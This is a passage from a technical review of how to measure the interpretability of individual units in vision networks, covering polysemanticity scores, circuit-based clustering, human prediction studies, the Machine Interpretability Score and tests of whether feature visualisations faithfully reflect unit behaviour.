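In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) combine three scores, each calibrated against a null. They study a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For each channel, they take the 50 patches from a 200-class dataset that activate it most and embed them with CLIP. They then cluster the embeddings with k-means, trying two to five clusters.

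The first component, $S$, is the highest silhouette among these clusterings. The second, $Q$, measures how well the clusters $l$ match the class labels $y$ of the source photographs:

$$Q = \frac{2\,I(y;l)}{H(y) + H(l)}.$$

Here $H$ is entropy and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing a patch's class reduces uncertainty about its cluster. $Q$ needs calibration because even a random clustering can score above zero. If all 50 patches come from different classes, any split into two equal halves has a $Q$ of 0.30. Shuffling the cluster labels also gives 0.30, so after calibration this score counts as chance.

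The third component, $D$ (not the mean distance used elsewhere), is meant to show whether the clusters have distinct meanings. Gupta and Kumar average the vectors in each cluster and compare the result with 1,602 text prompts. For cluster $j$, let $t_j^{(1)}$ and $t_j^{(2)}$ be the similarities to the best and second-best prompts. Then

$$D = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \big(t_j^{(1)} - t_j^{(2)}\big).$$

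This formula gives a high $D$ when the clusters are easy to name, but it doesn't compare the clusters with each other. If "dog" is the best prompt for both clusters by a wide margin, $D$ is high even though the clusters have the same meaning. The prompts also put each of 267 words into six phrasings, so the best and second-best prompts may use the same word, which would make the gap between them small even if the cluster is easy to name.

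To calibrate a score, they subtract the mean of its null distribution, divide by the standard deviation and pass the result through an S-shaped function, which maps chance level to 0.5. The index is the product of the three calibrated scores:

$$\text{PSI} = \hat{S}\,\hat{Q}\,\hat{D}.$$

A channel at chance on all three components scores 0.5³, or 0.125. Gupta and Kumar describe the product as a logical AND, but it is less strict than that. A channel with two perfect components and one at chance scores 0.5, about the same as a channel with moderately good evidence on all three (0.8³ = 0.51).

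The null for $S$ has a more serious fault. Gupta and Kumar apply one random rotation to all of a channel's vectors and cluster them again. A rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so the silhouette should also stay the same, apart from small differences caused by the random start of k-means. Calibrated against this null, $\hat{S}$ should be near 0.5 for every channel, whether or not its patches form groups. This is hard to reconcile with the published AUC for telling real channels from the null in the network's last two stages.

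| Score | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| $\hat{S}$ alone | 0.960 | 1.000 |
| $\hat{Q}$ alone | 0.890 | 0.934 |
| $\hat{D}$ alone | 0.820 | 0.874 |
| Full index | 0.940 | 0.987 |

(One sentence in the paper gives 0.599 for the full index in layer 4, apparently by mistake.) Even if the code used a sounder null than the paper describes, these figures would show only that the patches have some structure. They can't distinguish polysemantic units from multifaceted ones, because neither kind has random patches.

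#### Results by layer

The median channel in layer 4 had a higher index than three quarters of the channels in layer 3. High-scoring channels in layer 3 responded to things like fur, stripes and latticework, and those in layer 4 to dog faces, car wheels and bird wings. Gupta and Kumar conclude that polysemanticity grows with depth. Another explanation is that $Q$ and $D$ give higher scores to clusters that match classes and words, and such clusters are more common in late layers anyway.

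An earlier measure showed the opposite trend. Sadeghi (2018), in *Conceptual Content in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, counted how many of the 100 images that most strongly activated each unit came from each ImageNet class, and scored units higher the more evenly the counts were spread. In VGG16, the early layers scored highest. But a unit that detects stripes may respond to zebras, tigers and deckchairs, and it would score as multifaceted even though it responds to a single pattern. The two studies used different networks and counted different things, so neither settles how polysemanticity changes with depth.

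#### Patch swaps and sensitivity checks

To test whether the clusters matter to the unit, Gupta and Kumar chose ten layer-4 channels with a high index and replaced the most activating patch in an image. A patch from the same cluster raised the channel's activation by 0.15 on average, relative to its usual range. A random patch from an unrelated unit lowered it, and so did a patch from the channel's other cluster. The last result seems to conflict with the claim that the channel responds to both clusters, since that patch is also among its 50 strongest. The drop may be due to mismatched surroundings, such as when a piece of foliage is pasted into a picture of columns. Pasting patches from both clusters onto the same plain background would test this.

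In another control, they inserted a patch from the same cluster elsewhere in the image. The activation at the original position hardly changed, which they interpret as sensitivity to position. But the original patch was apparently still there, so little change was to be expected.

The sensitivity checks don't support Gupta and Kumar's claim that the rankings are robust to reasonable changes in the settings. Ranking the channels with the 10 strongest patches instead of the 50 strongest gave a rank correlation of about 0.21 with the original ranking. With the 40 strongest, all of which were among the original 50, the correlation was still only 0.42. Switching to another CLIP text encoder gave a correlation of 0.21 between the old and new values of $D$ for 200 channels. A set of ten feature visualisations would presumably give even less stable results.

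### Clustering by what drives the unit

CLIP embeddings group images by their similarity in CLIP's representation, but images can also be grouped by their similarity in the subject network. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) takes the images that most strongly activate a unit and clusters them by the activations of the unit's whole layer. One unit's images separated into apples and sports. Three more images shared a net-like pattern, but the method dropped them because it discards clusters of fewer than five images. Each remaining cluster gives a direction in the layer's activation space.

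The layer's activations reflect everything in the image, including things the unit ignores. If a unit responds to vegetation on the horizon, two of its images may look very different in activation space because one contains a boat and the other an aeroplane. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, therefore cluster the images by circuit, meaning the lower units that drive the response. For unit $k$, the contribution of unit $i$ in the layer below is

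$$R_i = A_i \, \frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i},$$

the activation of unit $i$ multiplied by the effect that a small change in it has on unit $k$. If three lower units have activations of 2, 0 and 1, and effects of 0.5, 0.8 and 0, their contributions are 1, 0 and 0. The third unit is active but has no effect on unit $k$, so it drops out.

They did this for the 100 strongest images of each unit in the second-to-last layer of three ResNets, and used k-means to split each unit's contributions into two clusters. Each cluster becomes a "virtual" unit, and a new image is assigned to the one whose cluster centre is closest to the image's contributions. One unit split into shaggy dogs and mazes, and another into printed letters and orcas.

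The PURE paper checked the split by cropping the images to the relevant patches and measuring CLIP distances within and between the clusters. PURE separated the patches better than clustering by activations, and almost as well as clustering them directly with DINOv2. This is good evidence because the clustering didn't use CLIP. In ResNet-50, splitting each unit's patches into two groups made the patches within each group much more alike for only a few hundred of the layer's 2,048 units, so most of these units seem to respond to roughly one thing.

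Two clusters don't suit every unit. Unit 1177 seems to respond to three things, and a split into two clusters hardly reduced the distances within them. Adding clusters doesn't solve this by itself, because those distances generally fall as the number of clusters rises, whatever the unit responds to.

*SPICE* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, ICML 2026) addresses this problem with a method that automatically sets the number of clusters for each unit. It also avoids propagation rules that depend on the architecture, so it can compare convolutional networks with transformers. The abstract gives no numbers and doesn't specify whether the images are natural or synthetic.

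*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) uses HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points, leaves out stray ones and infers the number of groups. The user still has to choose some settings, such as the minimum group size. DUNE clusters normalised contributions from the layer below, much as PURE does, but then divides the unit's incoming weights among new subunits, one per cluster. The subunits' activations always add up to the original unit's, so the network's output doesn't change.

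On a DINOv2 vision transformer, DUNE raised the coherence score from 36.2 per cent for the original units to 64.9 per cent for the subunits. The score is the weighted mean cosine similarity of a unit's 100 strongest images, measured in the network's own layer instead of a judge network's. Some increase was likely, because the clusters came from the layer just below in the same network. But in an outside check, three vision-language models compared grids of top images from different methods and chose DUNE's as more coherent in 67 per cent of comparisons, against 43 per cent for the original units.

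### From natural patches to feature visualisations

Each method has parts that also work on synthetic images.

| Method | Images scored | What it clusters | Number of clusters | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Kumar | Natural patches | CLIP vectors | Highest silhouette from 2 to 5 | $S$ and, with caution, $D$, but not $Q$, which needs class labels |
| *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* | Natural images | Activations in the unit's layer | k-means, without very small clusters | Directions to visualise |
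| PURE | Natural images, cropped for the CLIP check | Contributions from the layer below | Fixed, usually 2 | Contributions, which exist for any image |
| DUNE | Natural images | Contributions from the layer below | Inferred from density | Subunits to visualise |

Bağcı and colleagues point out that PURE's virtual units don't allow feature visualisation directly, because they are only labels for groups of images. DUNE's subunits have their own weights, so a researcher can run activation maximisation on each and compare the resulting sets. With PURE, a researcher can instead cluster the natural exemplars, then compute the contributions for each feature visualisation to see which cluster it falls into. If all ten visualisations fall into the dog cluster, the optimiser has missed the maze images that the unit also responds to.

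Clustering the visualisations alone can't reveal such a gap, and it can find groups that the optimiser created. In the earlier example of images on a circle, three images at each of two opposite points have a silhouette of 1, while the best clustering of six evenly spaced images has a silhouette of 0.27. The same unit could produce both sets under different diversity terms. The null for a set of visualisations therefore has to come from the same optimiser with the same diversity term, for instance by running the optimiser on units known to respond to one thing.

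### From groups of images to separate concepts

Even real, well-separated clusters don't prove that a unit is polysemantic. A hidden unit that responds to bell peppers might have one cluster of whole peppers and another of sliced ones. The silhouette score could be high, and each cluster would be easy to name.

The judge network may also separate images that the subject network treats alike. Unit 271 in the ResNet-50 that Dreyer and colleagues studied for PURE responds to toy windmills and dogs, apparently because the windmills and the dogs' ears both contain triangular shapes. CLIP puts the dogs and windmills in separate clusters, which makes the unit look polysemantic. The PURE paper raises the question of whether clusters should follow visual differences or differences in how the model represents the images. The second standard is better if the claim is about the unit. Asking people instead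 of CLIP wouldn't help here, since most would also see two themes.

A judge network could also make the opposite error and find one cluster where the subject network has two. The SemanticLens paper by Dreyer and colleagues gives the example of a zebra and a striped boarfish. A judge network represents their stripes as similar in meaning, but a classifier that has to tell the two animals apart may use them very differently.

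Contributions from the layer below are better evidence than a judge's distances because they show how the subject network produced the response. PURE and DUNE both assume that unrelated concepts reach a unit through different lower units. But different lower units can also carry the same concept. *Zoom In* describes such a case in GoogLeNet, where separate units for left-facing and right-facing dog heads feed a later unit that responds to both. Clustering by contributions could well split that later unit in two, even though the unit detects only dog heads.

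Switching units off can show whether the routes are independent. Bağcı and colleagues ran a similar test on LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images. They suppressed the subunits most associated with an object, such as a cake, and checked whether the caption still mentioned it. At several levels of removal, suppressing subunits preserved more of the other objects in the caption than suppressing the original units did. DUNE's subunits can therefore work separately to some extent. But the dog-head unit might also pass this test, because its left-facing and right-facing inputs are separate too.

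A more decisive test is to look for a simpler feature that both groups share and measure the unit's response to that feature alone. For unit 271, that would mean showing it plain triangles, with no dog or windmill. If they activate the unit about as strongly as its natural exemplars do, one shape explains both clusters. If they don't, and windmills without triangular blades still activate it, polysemanticity becomes the more likely explanation. Activation maximisation could help find the candidate feature, because it can produce a triangle without the dog or windmill that usually comes with it.

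## Agreement with human judgement

Most people would see two themes in the images for the windmill-and-dog unit, so human judgement isn't always the right standard for what a unit computes, but it is for what people can learn from the images. Researchers have tested this mainly with one task. A participant studies images that show what activates a unit, then chooses which of two new photographs activates it more.

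### Predicting a unit's response

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) were the first to use this kind of task for units inside a network, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Nine images that strongly activate the unit appear on one side of the screen, and nine that activate it very weakly appear on the other. Between them are two photographs, one from the top of the unit's activation range and one from the bottom. The participant picks the photograph that belongs with the strongly activating images, rates their confidence from 1 to 3, and then sees the right answer. A participant who guessed at random would be right about 50 per cent of the time.

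The share of correct choices measures how well the images help people predict the unit's response to real photographs. It doesn't measure whether the images look varied or show objects, because people aren't asked about either. The images for the invented edge detector would probably score well even though they have low diversity and show no objects.

Diversity could raise or lower accuracy. A varied set of images covers more of what a unit responds to, so a new photograph is more likely to resemble one of them. But variety also makes it harder to find what the images have in common.

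### Natural exemplars and synthetic images

Borowski and colleagues' first experiment tested ten participants, all familiar with convolutional networks, on 45 channels of GoogLeNet. The synthetic images were made with the 2017 method, including its diversity term. Participants chose correctly in 82 per cent of trials with synthetic images and in 92 per cent with natural exemplars, which the team had included only as a baseline. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with natural exemplars. Without reference images, they performed close to chance.

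A second experiment, with 23 participants and mostly different channels, varied how many images people saw.

| Images shown for each unit | Natural exemplars | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating image | 73% | 64% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating images | 91% | 72% |

Extra images helped much more when they were natural than when they were synthetic. Accuracy with the full set of synthetic images was also ten points lower than in the first experiment, although the layout was the same, so the result depends a good deal on the choice of units and participants. Laypeople did about as well as specialists.

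Nine of the channels in the first experiment were chosen because their images looked easy to interpret. People did only slightly better on these than on randomly chosen channels. The comparison is rough because there were so few channels and participants, but it suggests that images can look coherent to a researcher without being much more useful for prediction.

Participants also rated how intuitively the synthetic images explained a set of natural ones, on a scale from −100 to 100, for three units picked as interpretable. The average was roughly neutral and individual ratings varied widely, so testing an automatic score against such ratings will require many raters.

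The team then looked at which units people found easy or hard. Easy units tended to have images with clear object parts or shapes, while hard ones often had images that differed a lot from each other or didn't match any familiar concept. For one unit, only four of the ten participants chose correctly with synthetic images, but nine did with natural exemplars. For another unit, the pattern was reversed. The difficulty in these cases must therefore come at least partly from the set of images. For some early units, the lines in the synthetic images ran in seemingly random directions, and the team suspected that the diversity term was the cause. This suggests that diversity can lower accuracy, but the evidence comes from inspecting a few units with ten answers each.

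Stronger activation didn't make the synthetic images more useful. In GoogLeNet, they activated their units about ten times as strongly as the natural exemplars did. When Borowski and colleagues stopped the optimisation early to match the exemplars' activation, the images lost contrast and hardly showed a meaningful feature. In the later ResNet50 test of VITAL, however, images made with the same method mostly activated their units less than the photographs did.

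### Predicting the effect of an occlusion

A participant can sometimes choose the right photograph by elimination, without understanding the unit. In an example from *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), the weakly activating images make it obvious that the unit isn't a corn detector, which is enough to settle the choice even though it is hard to say what the strongly activating images have in common. The paper describes a control that replaces the strongly activating images with ones that carry almost no information about the unit. If the task measured only understanding, accuracy should then drop to 50 per cent. Some of Borowski and colleagues' participants did rely on elimination, and three of them said that the weakly activating images were important in their decisions.

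*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) uses a version of the task that makes such shortcuts harder. The participant is shown two copies of the same photograph, each with a 90 by 90 pixel square covered in a plain colour. In one copy, the square is placed where it lowers the unit's activation most, and in the other, where it lowers the activation least. The participant also sees nine strongly activating images, but no weakly activating ones, and picks the copy that activates the unit more. Doing this reliably requires knowing which part of the photograph affects the unit's activation.

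Fifty people took part in each of five conditions. The "mixed" condition combined natural and synthetic images, and the "blurred" condition blurred everything in natural exemplars except the most important patch. The team also computed how often some simple rules would give the right answer.

| Images shown, or rule followed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No images | 60% |
| Feature visualisations | 67% (68% in the abstract) |
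| Natural, mixed or blurred images | 66–67% |
| Rule: keep the main object visible | 63% |
| Rule: cover the patch with less contrast | 63% |

People scored above chance even without any images, presumably because they guessed that a unit responds to the most prominent thing in the picture. Feature visualisations raised their scores by seven or eight points, to only four or five points above those of rules that ignore the unit. Carelessness among the crowd workers is unlikely to explain the small gains, because the two lead authors took the test themselves and scored only one to six points higher.

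The ten-point advantage of natural exemplars in the earlier task disappeared here. One reason may be that they mainly help people match one kind of scene with another, which is useless when both choices show the same scene. The tasks also differ in other ways, so this isn't conclusive.

Participants' choices agreed more than chance would predict, but not by much. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was at most 0.40. People who saw only synthetic images were relatively inconsistent. This could be a rough sign of low coherence, since people who find the same theme in a set of images should tend to make the same choices.

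### Nine networks and a public dataset

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, reused the task of choosing between two different photographs to test nine networks, from GoogLeNet to recent vision transformers. They drew 84 units at random from each network, and 30 people judged each unit. With natural exemplars, accuracy was around 80 per cent for every network, and none of the newer ones did better than GoogLeNet. Feature visualisations were again less helpful than natural exemplars. They worked significantly better for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes than for an ordinary one, but still not as well as natural exemplars.

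Two further results limit what one can conclude from such accuracies. The first is that, for two networks, accuracy with synthetic images fell almost to chance when the team replaced the standard task's most extreme photographs with ones from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. The unit might respond to something else at these lower activations, which would make the test unfair. The team argued against this because the activations form a single smooth peak. But a single peak doesn't rule it out, since Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán's face unit, whose images change from human to dogs' faces as activation rises, could still have a smooth distribution.

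Second, accuracy with natural exemplars did not reliably predict accuracy with feature visualisations for the same unit. The two were moderately correlated in a few networks, but there was no general trend. A score that predicts how well people understand a unit's natural exemplars may therefore be a poor predictor of how well they understand its feature visualisations.

The team published the data as ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability (IMI). It contains more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed all the quality checks, and the images shown to people for 767 units. The accuracy figures are noisy even with 30 answers per unit. If people's true accuracy on a unit is 80 per cent, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 30}$, or about 7 points, so a gap of 10 points between two units could easily be chance.

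### The Machine Interpretability Score

The team estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units in this way would cost about 25,000 dollars. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the participants with a perceptual similarity measure and called the result the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS).

#### How the score works

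Let $E^+$ be the nine strongly activating images, $E^-$ the nine weakly activating ones, and $q^+$ and $q^-$ the two photographs to choose between. The first step is to compute the average similarity of each photograph to each group,

$$s(q, E) = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{e \in E} f(q, e),$$

where $f$ is the DreamSim similarity, a cosine. The next step is to ask how much closer each photograph is to $E^+$ than to $E^-$:

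$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-).$$

The choice is right if $\Delta(q^+)$ is larger than $\Delta(q^-)$. An S-shaped function $\sigma$ turns the gap into a probability of answering correctly,

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\big),$$

and the MIS is the average of $p$ over 20 such tasks for the same unit. The only fitted number is $\alpha$. The team set it to 0.16, using 5 per cent of the units in IMI, so that the scores would cover about the same range as human accuracy.

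Suppose the strongly activating photograph has an average similarity of 0.6 to $E^+$ and 0.3 to $E^-$, and the weakly activating one has 0.35 and 0.45. Then $\Delta(q^+)$ is 0.30, $\Delta(q^-)$ is −0.10, and the gap is 0.40. Multiplying by 0.16 gives a probability of 0.52, barely above chance, although the choice looks easy. Since cosines lie between −1 and 1, no unit could score above 0.65 with the formula as printed, yet the published scores go up to 0.99. Presumably the code divides by 0.16 instead, which gives 0.92 in this example.

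The MIS is closely related to the diversity score $D$. With natural exemplars, $s(q^+, E^+)$ is an average similarity between images that strongly activate the same unit, so it falls as those images become more diverse. The MIS therefore resembles Klindt and colleagues' interpretability index, with an added comparison to weakly activating images. Like the index, it can underrate a unit that responds to both cats and cars, because it averages over all nine images when a person may need only one good match.

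#### Agreement with people

The team compared the MIS with human accuracy for the units in IMI, and repeated the comparison replacing DreamSim with either LPIPS or DISTS, another perceptual distance.

| Similarity used | Correlation across single units | Correlation across network averages |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | about 0.5 | 0.98 |
| DISTS | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| DreamSim | 0.80 | 0.98 |

They simulated 30 noisy answers per unit and estimated that the correlation could reach at most about 0.82. DreamSim comes close to this limit, so IMI can't show whether a newer similarity measure would do better. These results are some of the best evidence available for choosing a distance for feature visualisations, and they fit Klindt and colleagues' finding that LPIPS matched people's choices only moderately well.

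All three similarities look almost perfect in the right-hand column because averaging over many units removes most of the errors, but LPIPS is far less accurate for single units. The networks also appear in 14 conditions, which seem to include the harder versions of the task, and any reasonable score would fall along with human accuracy as the task gets harder.

More convincing evidence comes from a prediction made in advance. For GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, the team picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units that nobody had tested, and ran the human experiment on them with 236 new participants. People did best on the high-scoring units, less well on randomly chosen units, and worst on the low-scoring ones. The correlation between scores and human performance was 0.85, though picking units from the two extremes tends to raise it.

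Nearly all of this evidence concerns natural exemplars. For feature visualisations, the team reports only a correlation of 0.95 across network averages. Correlations at that level differ little between similarity measures, so this result doesn't show that the MIS can rank single units by how helpful their synthetic images are.

#### Results from 835 networks

Because the score needs no human participants, the team could compute it for more than 70 million units in 835 networks. They estimate that the same study with people would cost over a billion dollars. Network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. More accurate classifiers tended to score lower (correlation −0.54).

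Scores generally rose with depth, but dipped in the first fifth of the network and again in the last tenth. This is hard to reconcile with Gupta and Kumar's conclusion that polysemanticity grows with depth, unless objects are easier to match than textures, for both people and DreamSim, however many kinds of object a unit responds to. The human data from 2023 don't resolve this, because most of the nine networks showed no substantial relation between depth and accuracy.

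The team also followed one ResNet-50 through training. Its average score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the data, then declined as the network became more accurate. The team suspects that the network first learns simple features such as colours, which are easy to recognise, and later replaces them with more complicated ones. Even before training, the score was well above 0.5, apparently because many untrained units respond to colour. A unit can therefore score highly just by responding to a colour such as blue.

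Zimmermann and colleagues hope that others will train networks to score well on such measures, but they warn that the metric will never match human judgement completely. A network trained this way could get a high score and still be hard for people to understand.

### The user studies of MACO and VITAL

Nearly all the studies above used the older Fourier method of feature visualisation. Fel and colleagues compared MACO with it on three networks, using the occlusion task. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that 174 people took part through the recruitment site Prolific. People who saw MACO images were significantly more likely to choose the right copy than those who saw Fourier images. The Fourier images made no significant difference compared with seeing no visualisation. In the 2021 study, the same kind of image helped by seven or eight points, but an effect that small is easy to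 miss when 174 people are spread over several conditions and networks, so both results can be right.

To evaluate VITAL, Görgün and colleagues asked 58 participants to rate visualisations and describe in their own words what they saw. Both the ratings and the descriptions favoured VITAL. The study also included an occlusion survey based on the earlier experiments. Ratings and descriptions measure coherence more directly than the occlusion task does, because they concern what an image appears to show. However, they measure faithfulness less directly, since an image can be easy to describe even when much of its content comes from the reference photographs.

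Both studies support the methods but offer little support for the automatic scores. In the MACO study, people and the scores ranked the same two methods in the same order, which would happen half the time with a random score. Plausibility, FID and recognition by other classifiers all ranked MACO first, so the study can't show which of them, if any, is a good measure. The same problem applies to the automatic scores that ranked VITAL above MACO and the Fourier method. Validating a score for single units would require comparing it with people's responses unit by unit, as Zimmermann and colleagues did for the MIS.

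### Asking about variety and recognisability directly

Some recent studies have asked people more directly what they see. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) showed 16 students without special knowledge of the field images for sparse autoencoder features and for ordinary neurons. The students answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" when asked whether each feature or neuron was interpretable, which took them about two hours. This comes close to a human measure of coherence, but a single question can't separate its two senses. Someone might answer "no" because none of the images shows anything recognisable, or because they show five clear but unrelated things.

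Free descriptions can separate the two. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 participants tried to name what a neuron responded to from five strongly activating photographs, with the important patches marked. The study took participants 25 minutes on average, even though it covered only two neurons, one for bare branches and one for water. The researchers excluded participants who gave no answer or a very vague one, such as "an object part", for both neurons. A measure of coherence should include those responses, because images that people can't describe should score low.

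None of the studies described here asked people how varied a unit's feature visualisations looked, or whether each image contained an object. The closest is the SemanticLens test, in which people judged the number of themes in patches of photographs rather than feature visualisations.

IMI includes the synthetic images that participants saw, so researchers could compute $D$, objectness and output entropy for each unit's images and check which of them predict accuracy, without recruiting new participants. This would be complicated by the team's adjustments to the strength of the diversity term, which kept activations comparable but made some sets more diverse partly because the term was stronger. A correlation would also show only whether varied or object-like images help people predict a unit. $D$ could be an excellent measure of how varied the images look even if very diverse sets lowered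 accuracy.

To test whether these measures agree with human judgement, researchers would need to show participants the images without a prediction task. Participants could say how different two images look, which would test perceptual distances; whether a single image shows an object, which would test objectness; and how many separate things the whole set shows, which would test cluster measures. Several people would have to judge each unit so that researchers could estimate how much of the disagreement between a score and the ratings comes from disagreement among raters.

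## High scores for images that misrepresent the unit

Suppose a naming error attaches the ten images made for unit 12 to unit 80. Their diversity, objectness and naturalness scores don't change, because they depend only on the images and the judge network. Detecting the error requires a measurement that involves the unit itself, such as a test of faithfulness, which is how well the images reflect what drives the unit on real photographs.

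Correctly labelled images can also mislead, because they may activate the unit strongly for different reasons than photographs do. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed that someone with access to a network can alter its visualisations while almost entirely preserving its accuracy. They then tested whether visualisations of unmodified networks have a similar problem.

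### Comparing activations layer by layer

If an image made for the "cat" output explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the layers before that output as photographs of cats do. Geirhos and colleagues tested this in GoogLeNet with images made by the 2017 Fourier method. They used output units because each unit's class name identifies which photographs to compare with its visualisations. They picked ten classes at random, made ten visualisations for each and left out photographs that the network misclassified.

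For each layer, they computed the Spearman correlation between the activations that two images produce. This compares the order of the activations from weakest to strongest and ignores their size. Let $\rho_{\text{same}}$ be the average for two photographs of the same class, $\rho_{\text{diff}}$ the average for photographs of different classes, and $\rho_{\text{vis}}$ the average for a visualisation and a photograph of its class. The scaled similarity is

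$$S = \frac{\rho_{\text{vis}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}{\rho_{\text{same}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}.$$

$S$ equals 1 if a visualisation is as similar to photographs of its class as they are to each other, and 0 if it is no more similar to them than a photograph of something else is. For example, if the average similarity to photographs of the class is 0.40 for other photographs of the class, 0.30 for photographs of something else and 0.32 for the visualisation, $S$ is 0.02/0.10, or 0.2.

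The team counted 138 layers and sub-layers in GoogLeNet, the largest of which contains 802,816 activations. They estimated that comparing every pair of images would take about 1,800 years, so they used a sample. They also smoothed the curve over seven neighbouring layers, so it shows broad trends rather than the value for any one layer.

$S$ stays close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network. In these layers, a photograph of a cat is about as similar to a cat visualisation as to a photograph of a pizza. $S$ rises only in the last third. Pearson correlation and cosine similarity gave the same pattern.

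Low similarity in the earliest layers might be harmless, because a good visualisation can have different colours and edges from a photograph. Low similarity in the middle layers is more worrying, because units there respond to more complex patterns. The rise in similarity in later layers is only weak evidence that visualisations and photographs share a path through the network. The optimiser has directly raised the activation of the class output, and images that reach the same output by different paths may still have similar activations near it.

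### Possible reasons for the low similarity

Visualisations look unlike anything in the training data, so any unusual image might get the same result. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues recomputed the two baselines with photographs from other datasets. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but is harder for most classifiers, and NINCO contains only objects outside those classes. In both datasets, two photographs of the same class were still much more similar to each other than a visualisation was to an ImageNet photograph of its class, except in the last few layers.

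This rules out an ordinary change of dataset as the explanation, but both datasets consist of photographs. The team acknowledges that a change from photographs to synthetic images may be much larger. Drawings or computer-generated pictures of the same classes would be a closer control.

Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026), in *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, show why such a control matters, since a realistic appearance doesn't guarantee that a network will process an image like a photograph. They used image generators to make realistic images matching the content of 793 photographs of scenes, and compared the activations of 64 units in a late layer of a classifier. Among units that a photograph activated strongly, the generated image produced a lower activation in 92 to 96 per cent of cases. Some of this drop was inevitable, because they had selected the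 units for responding strongly to the photograph. When they instead chose units whose concept matched objects listed for the photograph, the figure was 66 to 74 per cent. The generated images may also have left out some of those objects, which could explain some of the remaining drop.

The path check may also be too strict. Photographs of cats often share sofas, carpets and lighting, which raises $\rho_{\text{same}}$ through units that may contribute nothing to the cat output. A visualisation without the sofa would have lower similarity even though it was more faithful. Weighting each activation by its contribution to the target unit, as PURE does, would reduce this problem. The comparison also treats each position in a layer separately, so a pattern repeated across the frame can be counted as different from the same pattern in the middle. Averaging each channel over its positions would reduce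 this effect.

Passing the check doesn't prove faithfulness either. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a network trained on photographs where every cow stands on grass. A realistic visualisation of a cow on grass would pass, although the unit doesn't respond to cows.

### What the theorem rules out

The same paper examines when a unit's most and least activating images are guaranteed to reveal how it behaves on other images. Suppose a unit's activation lies between 0 and 1, and a researcher knows exactly which images produce the highest and lowest activations and what those activations are. The researcher may use any rule to predict the unit's activation on every other image from this information.

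A researcher who always guesses halfway between the two extreme activations is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem shows that no rule can guarantee a smaller error if the researcher knows only that the unit belongs to a neural network. For any rule and any unit, another possible unit has the same two extreme images and activations, but the rule's guess for that unit is wrong by at least half the range on some input.

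The proof is easy to follow if an "image" is one number between 0 and 1. Two functions can both have their minimum, 0, at 0.2 and their maximum, 1, at 0.8. One stays at 0 until 0.5 and then climbs to 1. The other starts climbing at 0.2 and reaches 1 at 0.5. At 0.5, their values are 0 and 1, so any prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. A second theorem shows that the researcher can't be sure whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

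Stronger assumptions help only a little. For convex functions, whose graphs never bend downwards, the guaranteed error is still at least a quarter of the range. Exact prediction is always possible for constant functions and for straight-line functions of a single number, but no unit in a vision network is that simple.

Adding more images doesn't guarantee that they represent the unit accurately. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two simple functions can share their five or ten highest points and still differ close to those points. A diverse set of visualisations or natural exemplars gives a researcher more information, but the unit's behaviour between those images remains unknown.

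However, the theorem concerns the worst case, and the error it guarantees may occur on an input that doesn't look like any photograph, so it doesn't show that visualisations of actual trained units are uninformative. People also predict real units' responses better than chance when they see visualisations. The team replies that anyone who succeeds with one unit would fail with another that has the same visualisation, but training may rarely produce the second unit. They argue that their counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn, but leave open how often networks learn them.

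They also tested whether simpler units are easier to understand, using human data on 84 GoogLeNet units. For each unit, they started activation maximisation from natural exemplars and measured how sharply the gradient changed direction between steps. People did better on units with smaller changes (correlation −0.36), but this held mainly for the first few steps. How far the whole search departed from a straight line was almost uncorrelated with people's performance (0.02). The team calls the evidence preliminary, and researchers can't yet use it to reliably identify units whose visualisations they can trust.

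### Natural exemplars and feature accentuation

One reply to these results is that visualisations were never meant to be used alone. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using them to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always alongside natural exemplars. Exemplars pass the path check automatically because they are photographs, but they also include things that merely occur together with what drives the unit. *Feature Visualization* argues that optimisation can separate the two. For the grass unit, the exemplars might all show cows on grass, and a visualisation of grass alone would suggest that the cows don't matter. Photographs of cows on sand and of grass without cows could then test that hypothesis.

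Another reply is to change the method. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a real photograph $x_0$ instead of noise and exaggerates whatever in it activates the unit. In simplified form, it searches for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_T\Big[ a(T(x)) - \lambda \big\lVert h(T(x)) - h(T(x_0)) \big\rVert \Big],$$

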